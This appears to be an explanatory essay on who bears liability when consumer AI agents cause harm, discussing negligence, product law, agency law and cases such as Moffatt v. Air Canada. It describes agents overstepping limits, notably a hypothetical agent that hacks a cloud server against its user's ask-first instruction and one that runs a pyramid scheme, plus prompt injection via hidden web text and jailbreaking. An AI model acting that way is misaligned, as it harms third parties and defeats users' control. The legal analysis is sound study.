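# Dividing responsibility between users and designers when AI agents cause harm

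## The parties, the harms and the legal terms

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card, without a person choosing each step. Consumers now use agents to shop, send messages and manage their accounts. Some of these tasks end in a loss, which may fall on the person who gave the task, the companies that built and sold the agent, the bank, the shop, or an uninvolved stranger. No country has yet written a complete set of rules for deciding who bears the loss, so courts and companies work mostly from older law about carelessness, faulty products and payments.

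Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives an example that fits this older law badly. A user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for no more than $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly drops the checked bags. The family has the wrong trip, even though the agent kept to its budget, every payment was authorised and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

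Card dispute procedures easily handle goods that never arrive and charges that nobody made, but neither happened here. Wagman accepts that these procedures may still help some users but argues that they do not settle who should bear a loss caused by the agent's judgement. The article also proposes fuller records of what users want and a duty of loyalty for agents. Wagman founded Integria AI, a company in this field, and may have a commercial interest in the answer. In June, The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* had already listed among the open questions who takes the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing.

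### The agent and the parties around it

A consumer agent can take actions that a chatbot would leave to the user. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), describes systems that break a goal into smaller tasks, fetch data from other services, make payments and remember past dealings with the user. When the authority wrote in March 2026, most agents that consumers encountered had narrow powers and asked for confirmation before acting.

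On 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended access to its personal agents, which it calls dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that detects a rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another example, the dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

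A single purchase by an AI agent involves most of the parties. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service for its agents, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026), the user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as Face ID. The card network issues a payment token, a stand-in with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details. The shop keeps control of price, delivery and returns. The card's existing protections still apply to eligible disputes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

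The parties are these:

- The user gives the agent its task and its access.
- The model developer trains the AI model that does the agent's planning.
- The agent company builds the agent on that model, chooses its tools and approval steps, and offers it to the public.
- The bank or card issuer holds the user's money or extends credit, and carries out the payments.
- The merchant sells the goods or services, and may run an agent of its own, as the airline does in the holiday example.
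- The third person took no part in the task and suffers from it anyway, for instance because the agent published their private data.

"Designer" covers both the model developer and the agent company where the difference between them does not matter. They are often one firm, as OpenAI is when a dot makes a purchase. When they are separate firms, the difference can matter a good deal. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government body, convened a working group of more than 20 Singapore lawyers, which led to *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026). The group observed that model developers shape an agent's basic behaviour but know little about how people will eventually use it. Firms further down the chain know more about the use but have less chance to change the behaviour. The group's list of parties is longer than the one here, with separate entries for firms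 that supply the agent's tools and for businesses that deploy agents in their own work.

Many of these parties have contracts with each other, which can set out in advance who bears which loss. The third person usually has no such contract. Only the parties to an agreement can ordinarily enforce it, so a stranger whose data the agent leaked generally can't enforce a promise between the agent company and the user.

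The user's role is also likely to change. Under Wallet's current rules, a person approves each purchase, but Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely to the agent, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. The user would then make one decision in words at the start, and the agent would make the rest.

### Five situations

Who should be held responsible for a $1,000 loss depends partly on how it happened. Most cases fit one of five situations.

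1. The user intends harm. Someone tells an agent to harass a former partner, or to order goods on another person's card. This is misuse: use of a system for a harmful purpose or in a way its designer forbids. Misuse is foreseeable if a careful designer would expect it.
2. The user's instruction is ambiguous. "Somewhere near the beach" leaves open whether a hotel 40 minutes away will do, and the agent acts on a reading that the user did not have in mind.
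3. The agent exceeds a clear instruction. The user has ruled something out, or has told the agent to ask first, and the agent goes ahead.
4. An outsider takes over the agent by prompt injection. Prompt injection is text that an outsider places in a web page, email or file, and that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. An agent comparing hotels might open a listing that contains, in hidden text, an order to forward the user's emails to a stranger's address.
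5. A thief steals login details that the agent holds. The thief can then enter the user's accounts directly, and the agent need not do anything at all.

IMDA's working group built much of its discussion on an invented case in which an agent exceeds its instructions. Alice tells her agent to check with her before it makes any purchase or opens sensitive data that she has not already authorised. She then asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Her details are in a document on a cloud provider's servers, which are down for maintenance. In its recorded reasoning, the agent notes that it would normally consult Alice before breaking in, but she is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks the servers. The hack prolongs the provider's outage and makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. Alice's instruction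 was very clear, and most of the victims are third parties.

Real cases are often harder to classify. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, retells a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao concludes that the request did not authorise the sponsorship, but concedes that when a user has approved broad outreach, ordinary language about the scope of an authorisation can support either conclusion. Yao mentions no spending limit and no order to ask first, so Heyneman's case is closer to the ambiguous instruction than Alice's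 is.

The holiday example also involves more than one situation. If the user gave the dates, the agent exceeded a clear instruction by booking flights for the wrong weekend, whereas the distance to the beach is probably a matter of ambiguity. Yao recommends that courts classify the step that caused the harm rather than the whole incident. That seems right, because one errand can involve both vague wording by the user and plain disobedience by the agent, and the two may call for different answers.

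Prompt injection and stolen logins both involve an outside wrongdoer, but they differ in who takes the harmful step. After a prompt injection, the agent takes it, using permissions the user really did grant, so the payment or message may look like any other from the agent. With a stolen login, the thief acts, using details that were stored with the agent. A design that never gives the agent the real card number, as in ChatGPT Wallet, leaves a thief less to take. It does not by itself stop an injected instruction from leading the agent to propose a bad purchase, so the user's approval is still needed as a check.

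### Blame, compensation and prevention

The word "responsible" covers moral blame, the duty to compensate and the duty to prevent harm. These are separate matters, so someone who asks only who behaved badly may miss who has to compensate the victim or prevent further harm. In the stolen login example, the thief is to blame, but the bank may have to refund the customer even though nobody at the bank did anything wrong. The agent company may have a duty to prevent the next theft, perhaps by not storing passwords.

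IMDA's working group distinguishes similar aims: accountability for those at fault, compensation for victims, and deterrence of harmful conduct. It weighs these against a wish not to discourage new technology. The aims diverge most when everyone has taken reasonable care and the agent still causes harm, which the group thought possible in Alice's case. No one is then at fault, so the law must either leave the loss with the victim or move it to someone who did nothing wrong.

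Parties can also be accountable to regulators. Hong Kong's banking regulator, for example, has told bank boards that they remain accountable for decisions their AI systems make. Solicitors Journal points out that this accountability may influence who has to pay the victim, but does not necessarily determine it.

### The legal terms

Only people, and bodies such as companies that the law recognises as persons, can owe duties or pay damages. An AI agent is neither, so every claim has to be brought against one of the parties behind the software.

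Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, which makes a person liable for the resulting harm. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused a loss of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen. If an agent company lets its agent agree to five-figure contracts with no approval step, a user who ends up owing the money could argue that a careful company would have added one. The cloud provider in Alice's case would find negligence harder to prove. IMDA's group doubted that its relationship with the agent company was close enough to create a duty, because a duty that broad might be owed to the whole world.

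A product defect is a fault in a product's design, manufacture or warnings that makes its maker liable for harm. The US law firm FKKS expects claimants to argue that an agent was defectively designed because it lacked adequate safeguards, did not require human approval for high-stakes actions, or went on sale without tests against foreseeable misuse. Courts would then probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. In a claim about warnings, claimants would argue that the company told people too little about the agent's limits and security risks. US product liability law developed around physical goods, and it is unsettled how far it extends to agents.

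Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to show carelessness, but generally still has to prove some other condition, such as a defect, and that the defect caused the damage. A company can therefore be liable even if it tested its agent diligently. The European Union applies strict liability to defective products, and under its new directive, software and AI systems expressly count as products if they reach the market after 9 December 2026.

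Comparative fault divides a loss according to each party's share of the blame. Say a user loses $1,000, and a court puts 30% of the blame on the user for ignoring a clear warning and 70% on the agent company for a weak approval step. The user recovers $700 and bears the other $300. If the $1,000 belonged to a stranger who was not at fault, the user would owe the stranger $300 and the company would owe $700. Some legal systems let the stranger collect the full $1,000 from either of them, and whoever pays can then seek the other's share.

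In the economic study of law, the cheapest cost avoider is the party who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 nonrefundable bookings, and ten are wrong, at $300 each, for a total loss of $3,000. The agent company could prevent all ten with a confirmation screen that costs $500, including the value of users' time. Users could prevent them by checking every booking themselves, at $2 of their time per booking, or $2,000 in total. The airline could offer free cancellation for $5,000, which is more than the loss itself. The agent company is the cheapest cost avoider, and a rule that makes it bear the $3,000 loss gives it a reason to spend the $500.

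The idea differs from comparative fault because it does not require the company to have done anything blameworthy. Wagman suggests asking the same question about agents and cites a precedent from the card industry, which shifted certain counterfeit-fraud losses to whichever party had not adopted chip technology.

These terms define what a claimant must prove and how a loss can be shared, but not which facts about an agent's task should count most. There are three main tests for deciding that. The user-conduct test is based on what the user asked for, approved, ignored or could reasonably have stopped. The system-design test is whether the designer made the agent reasonably safe for the uses and misuses that a careful designer would expect. The capability–constraint mismatch test is whether the agent's permissions (what it is able and allowed to do) allowed more harm than its constraints (such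 as spending caps, approval steps and a stop button) could prevent or contain.

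## Whether an agent's own choice relieves the people behind it

When Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed to the 24,000-franc sponsorship at Davos, no person had made that decision. Heyneman was asleep, and the company behind the agent had built a general tool and presumably knew nothing of the negotiation. Both can truthfully say they didn't make the decision, and the software that did has no money. If courts accepted both defenses, whoever first suffered the loss would have to bear it, and a company could strengthen its defense by giving its agent more freedom.

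### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). Matthias started from the common view that people are responsible for a machine if they can predict and control its behavior. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition by setting the rules it follows. But when a machine changes its own rules by learning from experience, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, even in principle. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible. Society could stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

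One reply is that developers contribute to an agent's unpredictability. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on the law of foreseeability, treats unpredictability as the result of design choices, since developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over systems that people can interpret and predict. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, adds that how much anyone can foresee depends largely on how diligently the creators investigated their system, and that they currently have little incentive to investigate. This reply works well against a company that never investigated its system, but less well against one that tested its agent thoroughly and still missed something.

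A second reply separates blame from compensation. Matthias's argument is about control, and the law has often made people pay for things they did not control. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives an example from Rome. Slaves there had no legal personality but could do business with a fund, the *peculium*, that their master let them manage. If the master had ordered a deal, creditors could claim the full debt from him. If the slave had made the deal as part of managing the fund, they could claim only up to the fund's value. Nobody had to show that the master foresaw the deal. The second rule works much like a spending cap on an agent's wallet, except that it also limits what the other side can recover.

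Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued similarly in 2021 that the responsibility gap is really four gaps: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability, and the active duty to prevent harm. A rule that compensates the victim may leave the culpability gap open, but it's not obvious that this matters to someone who wants $1,000 back.

The opposite danger is that blame lands on the nearest human, even if that person had little real control. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone." *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a Tesla driver who pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash with Autopilot engaged. A consumer who tapped "approve" on the thirtieth screen of the day might be in a similar position. Closing the responsibility gap by blaming whoever was closest would also be unfair.

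### The defence that the machine did it

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt was flying to a grandmother's funeral and relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly indicated that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" and found the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

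The ruling in *Moffatt* rejects the separate-entity argument but gives little guidance on how much care an agent company has to take. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, carelessly gave inaccurate information, and caused a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, points out that the airline offered no evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot, and apparently did not rely on any disclaimer in its website terms. A company that offered such evidence and relied on a disclaimer might have had a better case. Sookman also mentions a report that the chatbot did not use AI. If so, the tribunal applied a rule that courts had long applied to programmed computers. In 1972, for example, a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued.

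California has put the point into a statute, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not assert that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Two things survive:

- any other affirmative defence, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability (an affirmative defence is a reason for defeating or reducing a claim even if the claimant's facts are true);
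- other evidence relevant to the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

In the hypothetical case of Alice, her agent hacked a cloud provider's servers to book her a class. Under California law, the agent company could not argue that the hack was the agent's decision. Neither could Alice, because the law also covers people who "used" the AI. The company could still argue that a careful designer would not have expected an agent told to ask first to break into a server, that the outage would have lasted as long anyway, or that the provider's weak security contributed. The provider would still need a valid claim, such as negligence, because the law removes a defence without creating a new ground for suing. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted.

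The law may have removed very little. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reported in *AB 316* (2025) that no defendant was known to have used the defence successfully, and its example of an attempt was Air Canada's. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that judges would exclude all evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation and foreseeability. Late amendments clarified which defences and evidence defendants could still present. Matthias's argument is no longer a complete defence, but a company can probably still present evidence of how independently its agent acted, as long as it does so to show that it could not have foreseen the act.

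English law reaches a similar position without a statute. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement called *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It covers unintended harm and does not bind courts, though judges are likely to consider it. Its main conclusion on autonomy, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, is that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". A deployer is whoever puts the system into use. For a consumer agent that will usually be the agent company, though a user who runs an agent on a home computer might qualify.

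The taskforce treats misuse by outsiders differently. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes its analogy with a knife maker, who is not generally liable for a stabbing because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. An AI developer is in much the same position unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. An agent's own "decision" does not break the chain so easily, partly because there may be no other person to hold responsible. This distinction makes sense when a user intends harm, but it's harder to apply to prompt injection, where the harm depends on both an outsider's wrongdoing and the agent's own act.

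Some of the statement is less favourable to victims. The taskforce thinks that makers of general-purpose models are mostly less likely to be liable for uses they could not foresee. It also expects strict product liability under the UK's 1987 Act to apply mainly where AI forms part of a physical product, so a victim who can't show fault may recover nothing. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that nobody can be vicariously liable (liable for another's wrong) for an AI's acts, because another legal person must have committed the wrong. But some duties cannot be handed over, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, so a hospital that harms a patient through AI is likely to be liable even if it was careful in allowing the AI's use.

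### Contracts made by software

Whether Heyneman owed the sponsorship money is a separate question about contracts, which the taskforce left out of its draft, as CMS's *UKJT consultation* notes. American states began adopting rules on this around 2000, through the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Forty-nine states now have the Act, and New York has its own statute.

The Act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Section 14, which Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions* reproduces, allows two such programs to form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms. A program and an individual can also form one. Another section attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters included acts of the person's electronic agent, which they regarded as a tool. They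 foresaw that software might come to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if that happened.

So users generally can't get out of a deal merely because their agent made it without showing them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that agents can probably bind the people they buy for. But both it and Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) read the Act as letting a user undo a transaction if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct a mistake.

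That reading seems too generous, because the right to cancel in section 10 covers only slips people make themselves while using *somebody else's* electronic agent. If a shopper types 1,000 instead of 100 into a shop's ordering system that offers no chance to correct the error, the shopper can cancel by giving prompt notice, following reasonable instructions for returning the goods and taking no benefit from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms, but it can avoid the problem by adding a confirmation screen. When a user's own agent books flights for the wrong weekend, the user has made no error in dealing with the airline. The drafters left errors by the software itself to the ordinary law of mistake, unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching them. An airline that had no reason to know the dates were wrong will usually keep the money.

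### Authority, detours and frolics

The law on human agents who exceed their authority is much older than the rules for electronic agents. A human agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal (the person being represented) wants, based on the principal's words and conduct. For example, an agent told to "find me a flat to rent" can arrange viewings but normally can't sign a five-year lease.

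Apparent authority protects people who deal with an agent. If the principal's conduct leads a landlord reasonably to believe that the agent may sign a lease, the lease binds the principal even if the principal had privately told the agent not to sign. The belief has to come from something the principal did, such as giving the agent a title or honouring similar deals before, and not just from the agent's own claim. When the agent has neither actual nor apparent authority, the landlord can usually sue the agent personally for pretending to have authority.

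Under a different rule, employers are liable for accidents and other wrongs by employees acting within the scope of their jobs. If a delivery driver crashes after leaving the route to buy coffee (a "detour"), the employer is normally still liable, but not if the driver has taken the van away for a weekend (a "frolic"). People who hire independent contractors are generally not liable for the contractors' careless methods, because they specify only the result.

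None of this strictly applies to software. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) explains that a chatbot cannot legally be an agent because it lacks personhood of any kind. In practice, there is also no helper to sue when an AI agent causes harm, whereas in each of the older examples the helper can be sued and bears some of the loss when the principal escapes liability.

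### Yao's interaction types and the Davos deal

Yao tries to apply the older rules to AI agents by asking how the harmful step relates to the user's plan. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explained joint action through interlocking plans in which each participant relies on the other's part. Yao thinks people often treat AI systems as if they shared plans in this sense, and check less as a result, but does not think the systems actually share them. There are three types of interaction.

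- In pure tool use, the person controls each step, as with a search engine. Ordinary law on defects and warnings applies.
- In collaborative planning, the person and the system divide the planning. The user may set a goal and leave the means to the agent, which Yao compares to hiring a contractor. Or the system may advise and the person act, as when lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Professional negligence is the model there.
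- In autonomous drift, the agent changes its goals, or acts on new ones, without checking with the user. Yao calls this a computational frolic, which frees the user and leaves the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

To distinguish drift from collaboration, a court would check the interaction log for a chain of means and ends linking the user's goal to the harmful step. It would also ask whether the agent's permissions covered the step, and whether the step was high-risk and taken without confirmation.

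Yao classifies the Davos case as collaborative planning. A sponsorship is a way of getting into Davos, so the agent was still pursuing Heyneman's goal, but by means he had not authorised. Heyneman did not choose the contacts, the negotiating positions or the terms. On this view, a general request for meetings should not make the user answerable for a five-figure promise. Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard would require a spending cap or approval step, and the designer may be liable if the agent could accept payment terms without either. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent a blanket power to contract or pay.

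This is a sensible way to divide the loss between Heyneman and the agent company, but it doesn't settle the organisers' claim against Heyneman, because the contractor rule concerns careless harm and they complained of an unpaid promise. By analogy with human agents, they would need to show that Heyneman's own conduct made the promise look authorised. Their claim would be stronger if the agent wrote from his account and in his name. It would be weaker if they knew they were negotiating with software, since it would then be more reasonable to expect them to ask Heyneman before relying on such a sum. If the American electronic rules governed the deal, the messages might well count as Heyneman's own. He could therefore owe the organisers money and have a good claim to recover it from the company.

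The analogies also give a reason to relieve the user, but neither makes a manufacturer liable. In the older law, the contractor and the frolicking employee remain personally liable. To hold the developer liable, Yao needs negligence or product law, each with its own conditions. The distinction between means and drift can also produce odd results. Alice's agent hacked a server *in order to* book her class, so the hack would seem to count as an unauthorised means, and the victims would have to argue about missing safeguards. If the agent had drifted from its task and done the same damage for no reason connected with the class, Yao would make the developer strictly liable.

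### Two proposals: stop tracing, or trace better

Yao assumes that a court can find the point where an agent departed from its instructions. Mukherjee and Chang doubt that this is always possible. Their article describes "fluid agency", behaviour that is stochastic (the same request can lead to different steps), dynamic (it develops along with the user's conduct) and adaptive (it shifts as the context changes). They argue that tort law works as long as either the user controls the output or the maker can foresee the harm. Fluid agency, in their view, weakens both control and foresight, and makes the contributions of person and machine impossible to separate.

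They propose assigning responsibility by who had control beforehand, through design and deployment, rather than by where the harmful act came from. In high-risk fields this could mean strict liability for developers and wider liability for the businesses that deploy AI, with a reduction for those that can show good testing and monitoring. For common, smaller harms, presumably including a botched holiday booking, they suggest no-fault funds like the American scheme for vaccine injuries.

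Mukherjee and Chang's article on operational agency takes what they had earlier called a more conservative path, which would keep the inquiry into fault and give courts better evidence for it. A court would treat how the system pursued goals as a proxy for intent, how it predicted consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. It would then use a graph to link all three to the choices of developers, deployers and users, and to apportion blame among them. The AI itself would gain no legal status.

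In the Davos case, a court using operational agency would ask whether the agent was built to secure access at almost any price, whether it registered that a sponsorship creates a debt, and whether any safeguard kept it from making a promise while negotiating. The court could answer these questions, and the messages would show who proposed what. What the agent did is clear, and the dispute is over who should pay for it. The claim that nobody can separate the contributions therefore looks overstated for single purchases and bookings. It is more convincing for an agent that has absorbed months of a user's corrections and habits. Separately, no-fault funds are attractive where the loss is too small to justify a lawsuit.

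A weakness of operational agency is that its stand-in for intent does not show whose intent it represents. If an agent pursued its goal ruthlessly, that might reflect the developer's training, the agent company's settings or the user's insistence on results, so the graph has to include other evidence of whose intent it was.

### How far general foreseeability goes

Both AB 316 and the UK statement allow a defendant to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Much then depends on how the court describes what happened. Abungu (2026) expects claimants to frame the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the particular event. Almost anyone could foresee that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, but nobody could foresee that this agent would promise this businessman 24,000 francs.

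Negligence law tends to favour the general description. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole that Post Office workers had left unattended, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. The UK taskforce's phrase "acts of the kind in question" also favours a general description. An agent that can negotiate and send messages may foreseeably make a promise its user did not want, so the company behind it will find it hard to deny a duty of care to that user. Even if Matthias is right that nobody can predict the exact act, the company would still owe the duty.

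But the general description does not show who was careless. A company that requires approval for every payment foresees the same risk as one that requires none, and only the second has an obvious failing. The description also does not establish causation, since a user who would have approved the sponsorship anyway lost nothing through the missing approval step. Yao makes a similar objection about shares of fault. The model developer, the agent company, a user who has read the warnings and perhaps even the Davos organisers all know that agents sometimes overstep, so this knowledge can't explain why fault would be split 70% to 30% between them.

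A company may bear more responsibility than a user because its agents run far more errands. If an agent oversteps once in 10,000 errands, a user who gives it 50 errands a year has about a 0.5% chance of trouble that year and could reasonably ignore it. A company handling a million errands should expect around 100 incidents, can study them, and can spread their cost over its customers. That is a respectable argument for making the company pay, but it would apply equally to a company that had taken every reasonable precaution, so it supports strict liability without proving fault.

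To decide who was at fault, a court would need narrower facts about how responsibly each party acted on what it knew of the system's tendencies, which is close to Rane's test. In the Davos case, these would include whether the company had seen its agent accept payment terms before, and whether Heyneman had turned off an approval step or ignored a warning about it.

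## Judging by what the user did

The user-conduct test starts with the choices the user made. Sebastian Heyneman decided to seek a place at Davos, chose an agent to arrange it, and let it write to strangers while he slept. The user also knows what a task is for, which the agent company often cannot tell. A request to find someone's home address looks the same whether the user wants to send flowers or harass a former partner. Liability can also change what users do, because someone who expects to bear the loss has a reason to set a spending limit or do the job by hand.

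*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) defends a limited version of this test. Herbosch thinks developers are generally the cheapest cost avoiders, because they control training and safeguards and can spread the cost through their prices. But Herbosch argues that a doctor who knows a tool's error rate, or a person who replaces their lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings, should not be able to pass the whole loss to the developer. If they could, developers might hold back imperfect tools that are useful when used carefully. Herbosch concludes that users' accountability should grow with their capacity to make an informed decision about using the system.

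Under this principle, a user who understood a specific risk bears more responsibility than one who clicked through a general warning. Herbosch accepts that developers may be unable to explain the risks of very complex systems, and considers it illogical to shift responsibility to the users of self-driving cars. Users of consumer agents may understand some risks but not others. Anyone can understand that an agent with a payment card might overspend, but very few people can judge how likely it is that hidden text on a hotel's page will redirect it.

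### Four grades of conduct

A user's conduct can be anything from malicious to blameless, and four grades matter for someone running an agent:

- **Intent.** The user wants the harm, or knows that it is practically certain. An example is telling an agent to order goods on another person's card.
- **Recklessness.** The user knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason. Someone who has already seen an agent ignore a spending limit might connect it to a relative's savings account and turn off approvals.
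- **Carelessness.** The user misses a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, for instance by approving a nonrefundable booking without reading the dates on the screen.
- **Reasonable reliance.** The user behaves sensibly and the agent goes wrong anyway. Alice, who told her agent to ask first, had no reason to expect it to hack a server.

The consequences for the user depend partly on who suffered the loss. If a stranger did, carelessness can be enough to make the user liable, and intent or recklessness may also lead to prosecution or, in the United States, punitive damages. If the user did, their own fault reduces what they can recover from the company. Payment law has its own rules, and in the United States carelessness does not raise an account holder's liability for an unauthorised transfer.

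### When the user set only a goal

Intent is easy to find when a user orders the harmful act, but people mostly give agents goals. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through the freelance site Fiverr to register a company and run meetings. The user returns weeks later to find the scheme in full operation, having given the instruction but never intended a crime. Krook concludes that neither the user nor the developer would be criminally liable, and that the people hired would be liable only if they knew what they were part of.

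Krook examines four parties in each of five such scenarios and finds only one of the 20 clearly liable, a user who set out to commit a crime. This count overstates the problem, because five of the 20 are the agent itself, which cannot be liable in any scenario. Criminal law also deliberately sets a high bar for liability. A victim seeking compensation can usually rely on carelessness without proving intent.

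Even a user with criminal intent may not be liable for everything the agent does. Krook suggests that the user would be liable for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw that it was possible. That was once the rule in England, but since *R v Jogee* (2016) courts have treated such foresight only as evidence of intent. A user who told an agent to break into one email account might not be charged over a bank theft that the agent carried out without being told to.

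In negligence, the difficulty is foreseeability rather than intent. Krook gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an email. The user can foresee that the agent will write the text and send it, and so may be responsible if the message is defamatory. The two-hundredth step of a long task is much harder to foresee. Knowing in general that agents overstep does not show that a user was careless, so a court would have to ask what a sensible user would have done about the risk, and whether the agent offered an easy way to do it, such as a spending cap.

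Krook expects users' liability to grow as the dangers of AI agents become common knowledge, and proposes strict liability for risks that are already widely known. One model is the UK's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of an animal with known dangerous tendencies can be liable without fault. Krook concedes that such a rule would probably depend on foreseeability in practice. The rule also assumes that the keeper has some control. The owner of a dog that bites can buy a muzzle from anyone, but a consumer using an AI agent can usually apply only the limits that the agent company provides.

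### Misuse and shared fault in product law

A company sued over a defective product can use the user's conduct in its defence. It may argue that the product was safe in ordinary use and therefore had no defect, or that misuse caused the harm. Either argument can defeat the claim. The company may also argue that the claimant's own fault should reduce the award. Misuse that a careful designer would have expected is a weaker defence, because guarding against it may be part of the designer's job.

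The clearest case for the defence is jailbreaking, which means getting an AI system past its safeguards, often by careful wording. Krook compares it to altering a product after sale. Under US product law, a claimant has to show that nobody substantially altered the product. A developer could also argue that the jailbreak broke the chain of causation. Krook would make the developer prove who the user was, that this user jailbroke the model, and possibly that the model's safeguards were sufficient. He would also reserve the defence for sophisticated attacks, which is sensible because if one sentence of role-play gets past a safeguard, the main problem is probably the safeguard.

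Most people who lose money through an agent will have done something simpler, often just choosing a setting the company offered, such as a mode that skips approvals. It would be odd to call this misuse. Yao treats it as a decision to relax control, which may increase the user's share of fault if it was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk. It might even support a defence that the user knowingly accepted the danger. But Yao thinks permission to "send replies autonomously" would not excuse a design that lets the agent invent and send defamatory claims about a third person.

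Small differences in blame can matter a great deal. Suppose a user loses $1,000 and a court puts 55% of the fault on the user. In California the user would still recover $450. In Texas the user would recover nothing, because state law bars recovery by anyone more than half to blame. A court's view of one careless click could therefore determine whether a user in Texas recovers anything.

### *Mata v. Avianca* and the duty to check

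The best-known American decision about failing to check AI output is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim in which a passenger's lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers kept defending the citations after the other side and the court questioned whether the cases existed. The judge found that they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers and fined them $5,000.

Yao would divide the blame in such a case according to what the software showed. If it labelled the citations as unverified and displayed an instruction to check a legal database, the lawyers are mainly at fault. If it presented invented cases as ones it had retrieved, with no sign of uncertainty, the developer may share liability for negligent misrepresentation. The court in *Mata* did not have to decide this, because it was punishing lawyers for misleading it and nobody was claiming damages from OpenAI.

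There are good reasons not to apply a lawyer's duty to a consumer. A lawyer owes professional duties to the court and the client, is paid to check, and can look up a case in minutes. A consumer has no such duties and often uses an agent to avoid the work. The lawyers could also read the brief before they filed it, while an agent may act before its user sees anything.

Some checks are easy for anyone. A user who approves flights for the wrong weekend when the dates are plainly on the screen has less excuse than one whose agent read a hidden instruction. A fair duty for consumers would probably cover facts that the approval screen states clearly, but not anything that an ordinary user lacks the information or skills to check.

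### How well people supervise agents

Even that modest duty assumes that people read approval screens. Anthropic tested this with Claude Code, its agent for programmers, and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks, knowing they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

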